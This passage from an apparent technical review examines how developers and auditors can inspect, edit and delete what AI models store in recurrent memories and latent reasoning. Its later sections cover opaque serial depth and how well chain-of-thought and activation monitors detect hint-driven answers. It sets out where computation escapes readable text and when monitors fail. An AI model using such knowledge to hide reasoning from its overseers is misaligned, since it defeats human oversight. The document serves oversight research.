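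Mohan and colleagues report an average improvement of 8.27 per cent over seven models and six benchmarks, without tuning the edit for each task. On tests with longer texts, the steered Mamba-130M found a planted fact 92 per cent of the time, up from 84, and answered 76 per cent of questions correctly, up from 66.7. On one set of long-text tests, the average rose from 72.6 to 78.3 per cent for Mamba-130M, but only from 85.1 to 86.8 for the larger version with 2.8 billion parameters.

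The controls are less convincing. On a test of following instructions, the model scored 72.5 per cent both unedited and with layer 20 steered. Steering the neighbouring layers lowered the score to between 59 and 69, and steering random parts of layer 20 lowered it to 67. These results show that the chosen edit avoids the damage that similar edits do elsewhere, but they don't show a benefit. Yet the paper also reports a gain of 17.5 per cent on this benchmark, its largest, and an average gain of 23.3 per cent for the same model. An average can't exceed the largest gain if the two figures use the same units.

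The removal experiments make the explanation harder to accept. Next-token accuracy rose from 63.5 per cent to 77 per cent when Mohan and colleagues removed layer 20's activations, and to 78 per cent when they removed the parts that varied most with the input. Amplifying these activations also improved the model. The researchers suggest that the layer concentrates information too heavily, and that either change relieves this. That may be true, but an explanation that fits both results needs a further prediction to test it.

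The paper also introduces Stable-Mamba, a new architecture designed to avoid the bottleneck. It makes seven changes at once, and these were not tested separately, so Stable-Mamba's better scores don't show that the bottleneck was limiting Mamba's performance.

Accuracy depended heavily on the factor. In the search that selected 5, that factor raised accuracy from 47.0 to 48.5 per cent, while a factor of 10 gave no gain and a factor of 100 reduced accuracy to 28.7 per cent. For an auditor, the more basic limitation is that the edit can't change a specific item in memory, such as peanuts to almonds, though it may improve a model's use of its memory in general.

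### Small edits to latent thoughts

In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) made gentler edits, using Coconut and CODI versions of three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each model produces six latent thoughts before answering, and the researchers edited these thoughts during the run without changing the weights.

One edit turned the thoughts slightly towards the hidden states a model has when it writes out its reasoning. Another turned an early thought towards one saved from a similar training problem, and a third moved an early thought in the direction that makes the correct answer more likely. The fourth pulled the hidden states towards the vectors for likely words, and the last pulled them along a path that a small network had learned to associate with progress towards an answer.

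The edited model did better in all 120 of the paper's comparisons, by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points. The largest gain was on school maths problems, where the Coconut version of Qwen3-8B rose from 50.4 to 52.2 per cent. However, the paper reports no control with random edits of the same size. Such edits might also have improved the scores, since one of the Coconut models that Aswal and colleagues studied did better at arithmetic when they removed its thoughts altogether.

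The largest gain came from the edit that aims at the correct answer. A developer wouldn't know that answer in normal use, so nobody could deploy this improvement. Chang and colleagues may also have tuned the edits on the test questions. They say they chose the strength of each edit on a separate validation set, but the validation and test scores are identical for all five edits. They used the same strengths for the other models and tasks, so this concern is smaller there.

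Chang and colleagues' causal tests show how much an edit can exaggerate a state's importance. Removing all six thoughts changed 10.7 per cent of answers, while the edit towards the correct answer changed 24.1 per cent. Replacing all the thoughts with those from another problem changed 2.5 per cent. They call this last result the transfer of a reasoning plan, because 48.3 per cent of the replacements shifted the model towards the other problem's answer. I don't think that is much evidence of a plan, because so few answers changed.

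The accuracy figures also don't show side effects. If the same edit changed 24.1 per cent of answers and raised accuracy by 1.8 points, at least 46 per cent of the new answers were wrong. The paper doesn't report how many of these replaced correct answers, which a developer correcting an assistant's memory would need to know.

### Subtracting a fact from a matrix

Steering relies on directions that researchers have estimated from examples. A developer who has kept a log of the writes to an associative memory can remove one of them more exactly than steering would allow.

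In the two-write delta-rule example, the first write added (3, 0), and the state after both writes was (2.52, -0.64). To delete the first fact, a developer might simply subtract what the first write added:

(2.52, -0.64) - (3, 0) = (-0.48, -0.64)

A query with the second key, (0.6, 0.8), now returns -0.8 instead of 1. The subtraction damaged a memory the developer wanted to keep, because the second write had already changed what was left of the first.

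The second write's transition had turned (3, 0) into (1.92, -1.44), so the developer has to subtract that instead:

(2.52, -0.64) - (1.92, -1.44) = (0.6, 0.8)

This is the state the memory would have had if only the second write had happened. The second key returns 1 again.

When there are more writes, the developer carries the unwanted one through every later transition before subtracting it. This requires the later keys, correction strengths and any decay factors. In the Gated DeltaNet version of the example, where the memory halves its contents before the second write, (0.96, -0.72) remains from the first write in the final state. Subtracting that from the final state of (1.56, 0.08) also gives (0.6, 0.8).

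A purely additive memory needs none of this. Its transition matrix is the identity, as *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* points out, so later writes leave earlier ones unchanged. Subtracting (3, 0) from the additive memory's final state of (3.6, 0.8) gives (0.6, 0.8) straight away.

In *Kathleen Remembers*, Fountzoulas (2026) tested this kind of deletion on a very small model with an additive memory. The memory's keys are fixed random vectors that depend only on the last seven bytes of text, so anyone who has the text of a fact can recompute what the model wrote and subtract it. The model stored five facts at a time and recalled them with 82.5 per cent accuracy. After the subtraction, accuracy on the deleted fact fell to 4.3 per cent, close to the 3.8 per cent expected by chance, while accuracy on the other four was 84.1 per cent. Results were similar for texts four times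 as long as those used in training.

Fountzoulas also read the memory by itself, without the rest of the model, and accuracy on the deleted fact was again at chance. This check is useful because the memory could still contain a fact that is absent from the model's answers if something else outweighs it. He describes the method as forgetting with a guarantee. The guarantee covers the additive memory but not the model's other recurrent state, which also processed the fact. That state is too weak to recall such facts in this model, but it might be stronger in a larger one.

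### Correcting a fact by overwriting it

A developer without a log could instead tell the assistant that the allergy is to almonds and rely on the delta rule to replace the old value. This works well only if the correction produces nearly the same key as the original statement. *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers* tests how closely the two keys match.

*Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers* (2026) describes a simulation in which a memory stores an old value and then a new one under noisy copies of the same 128-number key. The score is the similarity of the final reading to the new value minus its similarity to the old one. The score was 0.999 without noise and fell to 0.738 at a noise level of 0.05, 0.384 at 0.10 and 0.128 at 0.20. At 0.10, the noise is about as long as the key. With an additive memory, the final reading was not consistently more similar to the new value at any noise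 level.

A user might say "I'm allergic to peanuts" in March and "the doctor says it's almonds" in June. Nobody can tell from the wording how similar the model's keys for the two sentences would be. If the keys differ a lot, the memory will return a mixture of the two allergies, and the assistant might avoid both foods or neither. Overwriting is also a poor way to honour a deletion request, because part of the old value may remain.

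### Nonlinear memories and deeper layers

Exact subtraction works because a matrix memory changes linearly, so a developer can separate the effects of different writes. In the deep memories that *ParaTTT* (2026) describes, a write to a hidden layer is the product of that layer's error and the activations that enter it. Earlier writes can affect both, so a later write might have been different without them.

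The problem appears even in a memory with a single weight w. Suppose it recalls w² instead of w, starts at w = 1 and learns by gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1. The gradient of the squared error ½(w² - v)² is 2w(w² - v).

1. To store 3, the memory computes a gradient of -4 and moves to w = 1.4.
2. To store 1, it computes a gradient of 2.688 and moves to w = 1.1312.

Without the first write, w would have been 1 before the second write. The error would then have been zero, and w would have stayed at 1. Subtracting the first write's 0.4 from the final weight gives 0.7312, which is too low. A developer could instead carry the first write forward as before, multiplying the 0.4 by the derivative of the second update at w = 1.4, which is 0.024. That removes less than 0.01 and leaves 1.1216, which is too high. The reliable method is to return to w = 1 and repeat the second write.

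Deeper layers cause the same difficulty even when each layer has a linear memory. A layer computes its keys and values from the output of the layers below it. If the peanut allergy affected what layer 1 returned, it also affected what layer 2 wrote at that token and at many later ones. A developer can remove the original write from layer 1 exactly, but the logged writes in layer 2 already contain some of its effects, unmarked. So for a whole model, deletion generally means restoring a state saved before the model read about the allergy and replaying the later tokens.

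### What a rollback can leave behind

Restoring an earlier state undoes a write only if the developer restores the whole state. *A Hippocampus for Linear Attention* (2026) adds a small cache to a delta-rule memory. Every token updates the recurrent state, and the cache also keeps exact keys and values for the tokens that caused the largest writes. The layer's output combines what it retrieves from both memories, so the developer would need to restore both.

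A fact about a new allergy may well cause a large write, because it differs from what the memory would have returned. If a developer rolled back the recurrent state but not the cache, an exact copy of the fact could survive, and the model could keep using it. An auditor who examined only the recurrent state would then wrongly conclude that the deletion had succeeded. The attention caches of hybrid models such as Kimi K3 pose the same risk.

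Leftover momentum can even write a deleted fact back. In the earlier Titans example, the weights and the momentum are both (3, 0) after the first write. If the developer resets the weights to (0, 0) but leaves the momentum, storing the second fact adds the correct (0.6, 0.8) plus half of the old momentum, (1.5, 0). The weights become (2.1, 0.8), and a query with the first key returns 2.1 instead of the 0.6 it would return if the first write had never happened.

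A check immediately after the reset would have missed this, because the weights were exactly right at that point. The developer should therefore let the repaired assistant run for a while alongside a copy replayed from a point before the fact was introduced, with the fact left out. The developer can compare the two as in the save-and-restore test, using new messages about food and about other things the assistant should remember.

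## Memory architectures built to be inspected

A developer can overlook a cache during a rollback because ordinary architectures don't limit where a model keeps information. A designer could limit this by dividing the memory into labelled entries and letting past interactions affect the model only through them. This may reduce accuracy or capacity, and past interactions may still affect the model in ways the entries don't capture.

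### One state for the user and the model

The user knows that almonds, not peanuts, caused her reaction. *Transfiver* argues that her correction should therefore change the state the assistant computes from, rather than add a sentence that a later conversation may leave out. The design keeps everything specific to past interactions in one state that both she and the model can change, while the weights stay fixed during use.

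The user can rewrite, retire or restore an entry. The model also updates the state as it reads new messages, and has to decide whether a message revises an existing entry or needs a new one. Even with a perfect editing screen, an assistant might read "the doctor says it's almonds" and wrongly add an almond entry while leaving the peanut entry in force.

The small model that tests the design has a set of slots, each with a key vector and a value vector. The model encodes the current message as a vector h, compares it with the keys, and gives slot i a weight α_i. The slot then contributes

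L_i = α_i W_o (tanh(W_v v_i) ⊙ tanh(W_q h))

where v_i is the slot's value, the W's are learned matrices, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. L_i contains a score for every possible answer. One extra term lets the model respond that no entry supports an answer. The model adds up all these contributions and logs each one.

An auditor can then compare the actual scores L with the sum of the logged contributions:

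gap = ‖L - Σ L_i‖

Suppose the allergy entry contributes -4 to satay's score and an entry about Indonesian food contributes +3, so the log adds up to -1. If a hidden cache added 2 directly to the score, the actual score would be +1, leaving a gap of 2 between the score and the logged total. The test model's program computes scores by adding the same terms it logs, so the gap is always zero, apart from rounding, and no experiment was needed to establish this.

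A zero gap doesn't rule out every hidden influence. If the cache changed h instead, the allergy entry's contribution might shrink from -4 to -2. Satay would again score +1, but the log would also add up to +1, leaving no gap. The save-and-restore test could expose that cache. The design requires every version to pass that test, but the log of contributions is optional.

### Corrections that last beyond one turn

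The main experiment in *Transfiver* uses 44 cases from real conversations in which a user states a value and later replaces it. A learned selector picks four entries from the state, and one of three open language models answers from them. The experiment compares leaving the old entry out of one prompt with retiring it in the state.

Omitting an entry and retiring it gave the language model the same lines on that turn, so it got the same 29 to 31 answers right. On the next turn, the omitted entry came back in 31 of the 44 cases, and the number of correct answers fell to between 19 and 23. The retired entry never came back, and accuracy did not fall.

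This difference follows from how the experiment defines the two operations. A plain text memory would do as well if it marked the old note in the file as out of date. Less predictably, when asked for the earlier value, the language models recovered it in only 14 to 17 of the 31 cases where the retired entry was available to them.

The language models also process the four entries together, so the log doesn't show what each entry contributed to their answers. Saving and reloading the state preserved the selection in all 44 cases, but the saved file does not yet include provenance, importance or usage counts.

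In a synthetic test, the small model stored the same four keys in two contexts. At least two of the keys had a different value in each context, as a password might differ between two projects. When every event carried a context label, four of five trained copies answered every question correctly. The fifth scored 48.6 per cent, although its log would have added up as exactly as the others'. It had apparently merged the contexts, storing about four entries instead of eight.

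After the experimenters withdrew all entries for one context, the successful copies answered from the other context and never flagged the lack of support. A user who deleted the password for one project could therefore get the other project's password.

### What a larger version would need

*Transfiver* describes extending the design to ordinary language as an open problem. One difficulty is that some entries matter only together. For example, a model needs both "Saturday's dinner is at Dewi's" and "Dewi cooks with peanut oil" to infer that Saturday's dinner may contain peanut oil. The test model looks up entries using the current message alone, so it can't use one entry to find another in a single read. PNS-Bind's protected slots failed on similar two-step questions.

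A larger model could combine the entries by passing them through many layers, but its output would then no longer be a simple sum of their contributions. If the warning about Saturday's dinner disappears when either entry is removed, there is no unique way to divide credit for it between them. The auditor would have to rely on test edits, which work for any architecture but cover only the questions the auditor thinks to ask.

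The designers would also have to make everything that persists between turns, including any attention cache, part of the visible state. They would need to show that a slot's vector holds no information beyond what its label describes, since a single spare number would be enough to record whether to recommend satay.

### Movement between learned landmarks

A transformer's feed-forward layers, also called MLP layers, use large matrices that are difficult to interpret. Zanarini and Ferrari (2026), in *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)*, replace each of these layers with a "memory cell" built around 128 centroids, learned vectors that act as landmarks. For each token, the cell works as follows:

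1. It measures how close the token's vector is to each centroid, which gives a set of starting weights.
2. It uses a learned table of transition probabilities to turn the starting weights into suggested destinations.
3. It adds a score for each centroid, computed from the token's vector, and converts the totals into destination weights.
4. It subtracts the weighted average of the starting centroids from that of the destination centroids, rescales the difference and adds it to the residual stream.

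Suppose there are two centroids, at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Starting weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the point (0.9, 0.1), and destination weights of 0.2 and 0.8 give (0.2, 0.8). Subtracting the start from the destination gives (-0.7, 0.7). An auditor can log both sets of weights for every token and see where it moved.

In three short texts, the first layer tended to send nouns, determiners and punctuation to different centroids. The last layer sent about 95 per cent of tokens to centroid 109, whether the text was a story, political news or science. The starting points differed between texts, so an auditor who logged only that layer's destinations would learn very little. Zanarini and Ferrari present these patterns as evidence about the model's structure and don't claim that each centroid has a clear meaning.

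The transition table is easy to plot, but it may be a poor guide to where tokens go. The destinations it suggests in step 3 are probabilities, which can't exceed 1, and the conversion to weights is exponential, so the table can multiply the odds of one destination over another by at most e, or about 2.7. In the trained model, the largest probability leaving a centroid averaged less than 0.283, which allows a factor of about 1.3. The scores computed from the token have no such limit, and they come from learned matrices that nobody can read directly.

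The design also leaves attention unchanged. The centroids, like other weights, mostly hold shared knowledge from training. A user's mention of her allergy would reach later tokens mainly through the ordinary key-value cache, so an auditor could inspect every centroid and not find the allergy.

### Tying latent thoughts to written steps

Designers can also use training to make latent thoughts more readable. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, began with a failure in Coconut, whose accuracy could collapse to 12.5 per cent when they increased the number of latent thoughts to five. The thoughts had become nearly identical, and readouts of them showed mostly numbers and few of the operators needed to combine them.

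The remedy is to train the main model using written solutions and an auxiliary decoder. The decoder is a second language model that receives only one latent thought and is trained to write the corresponding step, such as "3 × 4 = 12". Gradients from its errors pass back through the thought into the main model. Training minimises a weighted sum of two losses, one for the written steps and one for the final answer. The main model answers without the decoder, but an auditor can reattach it to read the thoughts.

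The decoder affects what the model learns. It raised the accuracy of a GPT-2 version of Coconut from 36.6 to 44.8 per cent. But it doesn't guarantee that the trained model uses the step the decoder reads.

Suppose a problem asks for 3 × 4 + 5, and the first latent thought is (12, 17). The decoder could read the first number and write "3 × 4 = 12", while the main model takes its answer, 17, from the second. Both losses would be as low as possible. Changing the 12 to 13 would change the decoder's text but not the answer. To find out whether a real model works this way, an auditor would have to edit the part of the thought that the decoder uses and see whether the answer changes.

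A capable decoder can also add content of its own. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) compared such a decoder with a more direct method. The paper's model, LOTUS, passes 150 latent positions through the same network several times, then uses its own output layer to predict one token of the written solution at each position. With this readout, the correct token ranked first 70.9 per cent of the time.

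In a version trained with an auxiliary decoder, the figure was 64.5 per cent when the decoder continued from its own words and 84.3 per cent when the researchers gave it the correct preceding words. The higher score depends partly on text that an auditor wouldn't have. Even in the direct version, LOTUS computes its answer from the latent vectors, not from the decoded steps, so a wrong step in the readout could accompany a correct answer.

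Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested whether the decoder's text helps to detect when a hint has changed a model's answer. They added hints such as "I think the answer is 1020" to questions and trained monitors to detect these changes. The models answering the questions had 1 billion parameters and extra training that made them follow hints.

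On an unfamiliar set of maths problems, a monitor given the decoder's text had an AUROC of 74 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for a monitor given only the final answer and 85 per cent for a probe on the model's activations. For a model that reasons in writing, a monitor given the reasoning and answer had an AUROC of 89 per cent. On general-knowledge questions, the decoder produced an uninformative phrase beginning with "People" for every latent thought.

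Ferreira and colleagues cite earlier findings that models can answer such questions equally well without their latent thoughts. If so, the decoder was describing states that the model hardly needed. The researchers suggest that future designs could reserve some latent slots and train them directly on what a monitor needs to detect. This would make the warning easier to find, but the model could still act on information held elsewhere.

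### The price in accuracy and capacity

For latent reasoning, making the thoughts more readable can improve accuracy. The table shows the percentage of school maths problems each method solved.

| Base model | Written steps | CODI | CODI with decoder | LOTUS, direct readout | LOTUS with decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 42.7 | 42.0 | 42.6 | 44.1 | 35.5 |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 58.4 | 52.7 | 56.1 | 57.3 | 55.4 |
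| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 71.5 | 60.8 | 62.3 | 70.0 | 69.9 |

The decoder improved CODI at every size, but the larger models remained well behind written reasoning. Wei and colleagues report that the model with 8 billion parameters scored 64.1 per cent with the decoder, against 71.7 per cent for written reasoning. LOTUS nearly closes the gap at 3 billion parameters. Its looped network scored 63.3 per cent without training on the written steps, so the supervision that makes its reasoning readable also adds 6.7 points of accuracy.

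LOTUS's main advantage over written steps is speed. Its reasoning phase took 133 milliseconds per problem, compared with 339 for written steps. But the method needs training problems with written solutions (385,000 here), which may not exist for the tasks an assistant performs over several months.

The graph memory transformer predicted text less accurately than a larger ordinary transformer. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 36.6 with 82.2 million parameters, compared with 26.9 for the ordinary transformer with 103 million. Zanarini and Ferrari did not train an ordinary model of equal size, so the centroids may account for only part of the difference. The two models' scores on four standard benchmarks were within 2 percentage points of each other, but this is weak evidence that they are equally capable. On WinoGrande, which offers two choices per question, they scored 51.5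 and 50.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Capacity is harder to compare because the designs store different things. In the synthetic test in *Transfiver*, the state held eight values, each with 16 possibilities. That is at most 8 × 4 = 32 bits, about as much as two tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary can carry. LOTUS has room for 150 latent positions, but it uses them for one problem and has no way to keep them afterwards.

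A text file can hold far more, and people can read all of it, but a model that has to condense the file will lose information. *Transfiver* cites Patel's *Supersede* (2026), in which an agent's accuracy on facts that had changed fell from 92 to 77 per cent when it kept a limited memory of its own instead of the full conversation. The drop in accuracy grew as conversations got longer.

### When a label outlives its meaning

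A note such as "allergic to peanuts" means the same thing to the user after the developer retrains the assistant. The new model may respond to the note differently, but the user can still check it and reword it. A label attached to a vector can become wrong after retraining, even if no one edits the label, because the vector may represent something different in the new model.

While the graph memory transformer is training, a maintenance procedure runs every 110 steps and replaces centroids that tokens rarely use. If two centroids have become nearly identical, it keeps the more heavily used one and gives the other a new vector. An auditor who had labelled a centroid "punctuation" might later find an unrelated vector under the same number.

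The model also moves centroids towards the tokens assigned to them as it processes text, and Zanarini and Ferrari left these updates on during evaluation. If a developer left them on in a deployed assistant, one user's text could change how the model processed the next user's. The centroids would then be part of the state, so an auditor would have to save them. Freezing the centroids would prevent this, but the published scores come from a model whose centroids could move.

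An auxiliary decoder can become outdated if the developer trains the main model further without the loss for written steps, because nothing then keeps the latent thoughts in the form the decoder was trained to read. The developer could train a new decoder on the finished model, but it would only be a probe, with no influence on how the model forms its thoughts.

*Transfiver* avoids drift during use by keeping the weights fixed, but a developer will eventually want to update them. Suppose the state stores allergies under the key (1, 0) and favourite foods under (0.6, 0.8). If the updated model turns a question about allergies into the query (0.6, 0.8), the query's similarity is 0.6 to the allergy key and 1 to the favourite-foods key. The assistant could then answer "satay" when asked what the user must avoid, even though the entries and their labels have not changed. The developer can guard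 against this by keeping the original text of every entry and recomputing the keys and values after each update. Repeating a fixed set of edits would then show whether each entry still controls answers about the topic on its label.

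## How much computation passes unread, and what developers should disclose

If a developer keeps every memory entry as text, an auditor can read what passes from one session to the next, though not the computation within a session. Opaque serial depth measures how long a chain of unread computation can get. It depends on the system's design, not the contents of its memory, so a developer can estimate it before training.

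### Counting the steps

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a system can do without an intermediate step that people can interpret. To measure length, the paper treats a network as a circuit of gates, each performing one simple operation on at most two numbers. Operations that don't depend on each other can happen at the same time, so they count as one step. For example, adding eight numbers takes three steps: four sums of two numbers, then two sums of the results, then one final sum.

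The simplest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first layer takes two steps, multiplying the input by its weights and applying a simple function to the results. The second takes four: a multiplication, two rounds of addition and the function. The output takes three, for a total of nine.

In an ordinary transformer, results from the last layer can reach the first layer only if the model writes a token and reads it back. So however much the model writes, the longest chain of steps without a readable token is one forward pass, which is a single run through all the layers. Within that pass, the network can do a lot of work in parallel but only a limited number of steps in sequence. Complexity theorists widely believe that longer computations can solve some problems, including a form of planning, that shallow circuits of reasonable size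 can't.

A system's exact depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Nobody has a practical way to find that circuit, so the published figures are upper bounds. They limit how long a chain of unread computation could be, but the model may not use a chain that long.

### A worked estimate

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

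depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the width of the residual stream (how many numbers it has), S is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms appear because adding n numbers in pairs takes about log₂ n rounds.

Take a model with 64 layers, a width of 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens. The two logarithms are 12 and 17, so

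64 × (4 × 12 + 17 + 17) = 64 × 82 = 5,248

Doubling the length of the text would add only 64 steps, while doubling the number of layers would double the total.

Suppose this model has an opaque memory. In each session it reads a stored vector, runs it through all its layers and stores the result for the next session. After 100 sessions, the longest unread chain is 100 × 5,248 = 524,800 steps, even if each session contributes only one pass. If the model instead wrote its notes in words, the longest unread chain would still be 5,248 steps.

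Sheffield and colleagues estimate that every open model that reasons in writing has a depth of 17,000 or less, and they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. The chain of 100 sessions has a depth about 31 times their upper limit for open models.

These figures depend heavily on the counting rules. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues got 5,728 from an automatic calculator and 4,490 by hand. Sheffield and colleagues got 1,954 (1,976 with their approximate formula), mainly because they let a single gate compute any function of two 32-bit values. A company could therefore make its model look almost three times shallower by changing the method, so figures are only comparable if they were calculated in the same way.

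### Which text counts as readable

The result also depends on which points in the computation count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide. One is to test whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what they find at that point. The other is to ask what training optimised that point to do. Sheffield and colleagues build on the second approach, because a developer can apply it before the model exists. They count text as readable if it meets three conditions:

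1. Pretraining first taught the model to produce material there that people can understand, such as prose or computer code.
2. The model can output only tokens whose meanings come from that training, apart from a few markers with defined meanings.
3. Nobody has changed the model so that it uses the tokens as a code for some other kind of data.

They also exclude tokens that training treats as continuous quantities, by sending gradients back through them to adjust the model.

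The third condition could disqualify a memory written entirely in English. A developer might train a natural language autoencoder to turn the assistant's stored vector into a description and back again, then keep only the description. The description would look like ordinary notes, but training would have optimized its words to reproduce the vector, so "enjoys long walks" might come to mean something unrelated to walking. Sheffield and colleagues class such a system as opaque.

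Their rule is lenient in other respects. They still count a model's written reasoning as readable if ordinary training gradually turns it into gibberish. They accept this so that developers can settle the classification in advance. A low depth therefore means that long reasoning has to pass through text, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow that text.

Sheffield and colleagues discuss a stricter requirement, that a model should behave the same when another system paraphrases its reasoning, but they left it out of their definition because nobody can test it before training. A developer could use the same idea to test a text memory. If the assistant's notes say "allergic to peanuts, prefers quick dinners", the developer could change this to "has a peanut allergy, likes fast evening meals" and compare the suggestions. A difference might mean that the original wording carried extra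 information. It might also mean only that the paraphrase removed words that express uncertainty, which can hurt performance.

### How memory designs compare

The table shows how the main designs affect depth under their definition.

| Design | Effect on depth |
|---|---|
| Notes or summaries in text | None |
| Mamba layers | Moderate increase |
| DeltaNet layers, including those in Kimi K3 | Moderate increase, somewhat larger than for Mamba |
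| Looped transformer, which repeats its layers before each token | Multiplied by the number of loops |
| Latent thoughts | Multiplied by the number of thoughts |
| Opaque memory bank | Grows with the longest chain of memories |
| Test-time training | Grows with the number of weight updates during a run |

It may seem odd that Mamba does so well, since it carries an opaque state through the whole text. The reason is that its updates can be regrouped. If b_t stands for what the model adds at token t, two updates in a row give

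s_2 = A_2 (A_1 s_0 + b_1) + b_2 = (A_2 A_1) s_0 + (A_2 b_1 + b_2)

Two updates combined have the same form as a single update. A circuit can therefore combine 1,024 updates in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and finish in ten rounds. The definition allows any circuit that computes the same function, so this circuit counts even though developers usually run Mamba one token at a time. Updates generally can't be regrouped this way in a recurrent network that applies a nonlinear function to its state at every token. For such networks, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a bound that grows in proportion to the length of the text.

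Mamba's low depth should give little reassurance to someone auditing its memory. The depth calculation counts the user's messages as readable whether or not anyone keeps them. If a developer deletes the transcripts and saves only the recurrent state, the depth stays the same, but an auditor can no longer read what the user said. Depth also doesn't measure how much information a state holds. Storing the fact that a user has a peanut allergy takes very little sequential computation, and so does storing a thousand other facts alongside it.

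An opaque memory bank has no fixed depth. The model can read an item, process it further and write it back any number of times, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues find no limit on depth that depends only on the model's size and the length of the text. Counting the writes would give a limit, but they expect it to be too high to be reassuring.

Sheffield and colleagues find such slow loops somewhat less worrying than latent thoughts, which can follow each other within a single answer. They describe an alternative rule that would ignore loops that take only one step per day or week. Under that rule, an assistant that updated its opaque memory every night would stay at a depth of 5,248, however many updates it made. Someone looking for hidden plans within a single conversation might accept this, but the figure would not help an auditor find out what the assistant has built up over several months.

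### Disputed cases

Test-time training is a borderline case. Sheffield and colleagues count weight updates during a run because a model could use them to carry results from its last layer back to its first. They accept that other reasonable definitions might exempt the simplest versions, in which the model only learns to predict the text it is reading. They are firmer about counting Tandon and colleagues' method, because an outer training process optimises its updates to be useful later in the run.

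They don't count training between runs, which they regard as a process outside the AI system. Suppose one assistant stores the peanut allergy in its weights during the conversation, and another does so through overnight fine-tuning. Only the first has greater depth as a result, but an auditor would find the allergy equally hard to read in both.

Redwood Research, where Sheffield and colleagues did this work, describes one result as a plain flaw in the definition. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rescales a small set of numbers by repeating the same operation many times. It does this twice in each of its 61 layers, and each time adds about 100 steps:

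61 × 2 × 100 = 12,200

Each of these calculations takes in only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it can't involve any reasoning worth monitoring. Excluding them makes the deepest path 25 per cent shorter. Kimi K3 is a less clear case, and Redwood Research considers its extra depth somewhat concerning, but probably less so than the same depth from additional ordinary layers.

Unread computation can also increase greatly with little change in depth. Suppose 100 agents each do one forward pass and send the resulting vectors to a coordinating agent, which does one more. The longest chain is two passes, or 10,496 steps for the model above, but 101 passes are unread. Redwood Research therefore suggests a second measure, the total computation in any group of models that exchange information without readable text. This measure would apply to a shared opaque memory that many agents write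 to at once.

### Whether reading internals can replace readable text

High depth would matter less if researchers could read the vectors that pass between steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case that they sometimes can. DiffusionGemma is a Google model that drafts a whole block of tokens at once and revises it in up to 48 steps. Each step passes the current draft and one vector per position to the next.

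DiffusionGemma's depth is at most 608,016 if the information passed between steps is unreadable. That is 28.6 times the figure for Gemma 4 26B, the model it was adapted from. If people can read that information, the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times the Gemma figure. These numbers come from the automatic calculator, so they aren't comparable with the ceiling of 17,000. In practice the model usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, which would cut the 608,016 figure to about a third.

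Each vector is a mixture of the vectors for tokens in the vocabulary, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each token. Engels and colleagues reduced this mixture to the eight most likely tokens at each position, or to those with a probability above 0.03. Either way, the model did as well as before on coding, maths and science benchmarks. On 800 user prompts, the tokens above the probability threshold were mostly guesses at the final token in that position or a nearby one. The top eight included many that made no sense, because the model often gave its first choice a high probability and the other seven were arbitrary.

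This is good evidence that the model doesn't need much hidden content in the vectors for ordinary tasks. It doesn't rule out hidden content that matters only in rare cases, because benchmark averages wouldn't reveal it. The reduced vectors also keep the exact probability of each remaining token, so someone who read only the words would miss any information in those numbers.

Engels and colleagues also found DiffusionGemma about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4. But they say readable snapshots don't fully explain how the model reached its answer, since any word in the draft can change at any step and later words can influence earlier ones. They warn that their results depend on this design, which biases the vectors towards words. Extensive training that rewards only correct answers, for example, could make a future model's vectors much harder to read.

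Sheffield and colleagues classify DiffusionGemma as having high depth anyway, because pretraining on human text doesn't give the mixed vectors a clear meaning. They call the DeepMind research worthwhile, but they expect reading internals to work less well as models grow and think it is unlikely to fully replace readable reasoning. Models that can reason at length without words, they add, may develop concepts that people don't share or follow several lines of thought at once. They offer no experiment that tests these forecasts, but they cite *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute, for the broader claim that some architecture changes could make written reasoning much less useful for oversight.

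The two groups are partly answering different questions. The DeepMind researchers examined a finished model and found that people could read most of what passed between its steps. Sheffield and colleagues want a rule that a company can apply before it spends money on training, when there are no vectors to examine.

### Comparing written and latent reasoning

Ferreira and colleagues compared the two kinds of reasoning directly in August 2026 by testing how well monitors could detect that a hint had changed a model's answer. They concluded that the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals mattered more for detection than whether the model reasoned in words. In most of their tests, the best monitor was a probe on the activations at the answer.

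Written reasoning was most useful for detecting a hint's influence when the reasoning contradicted the answer. When the hint had changed the answer to a maths question, that answer disagreed with the last written calculation in 79 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent otherwise. When the hint had changed the answer to a general-knowledge question, that answer was missing from the reasoning in only 26 per cent of cases, compared with 7 per cent otherwise. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that general-knowledge questions are more open-ended, so a model can write plausible support for the hint's answer.

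To check that such mismatches help the monitor, they created artificial ones by replacing the written reasoning in the hint-driven general-knowledge cases with reasoning from other questions. The monitor's AUROC rose from 68 to 82 per cent.

Their conclusion holds up less well on unfamiliar questions. When they moved the probes to a different set of questions about social situations, performance fell by 5 points for the models that reason in writing, but by 17 and 25 points for the two latent designs. For one latent design, the probe's AUROC was 53 per cent, barely better than guessing. An auditor relying on that probe would not have known it had stopped working unless someone had labelled new examples.

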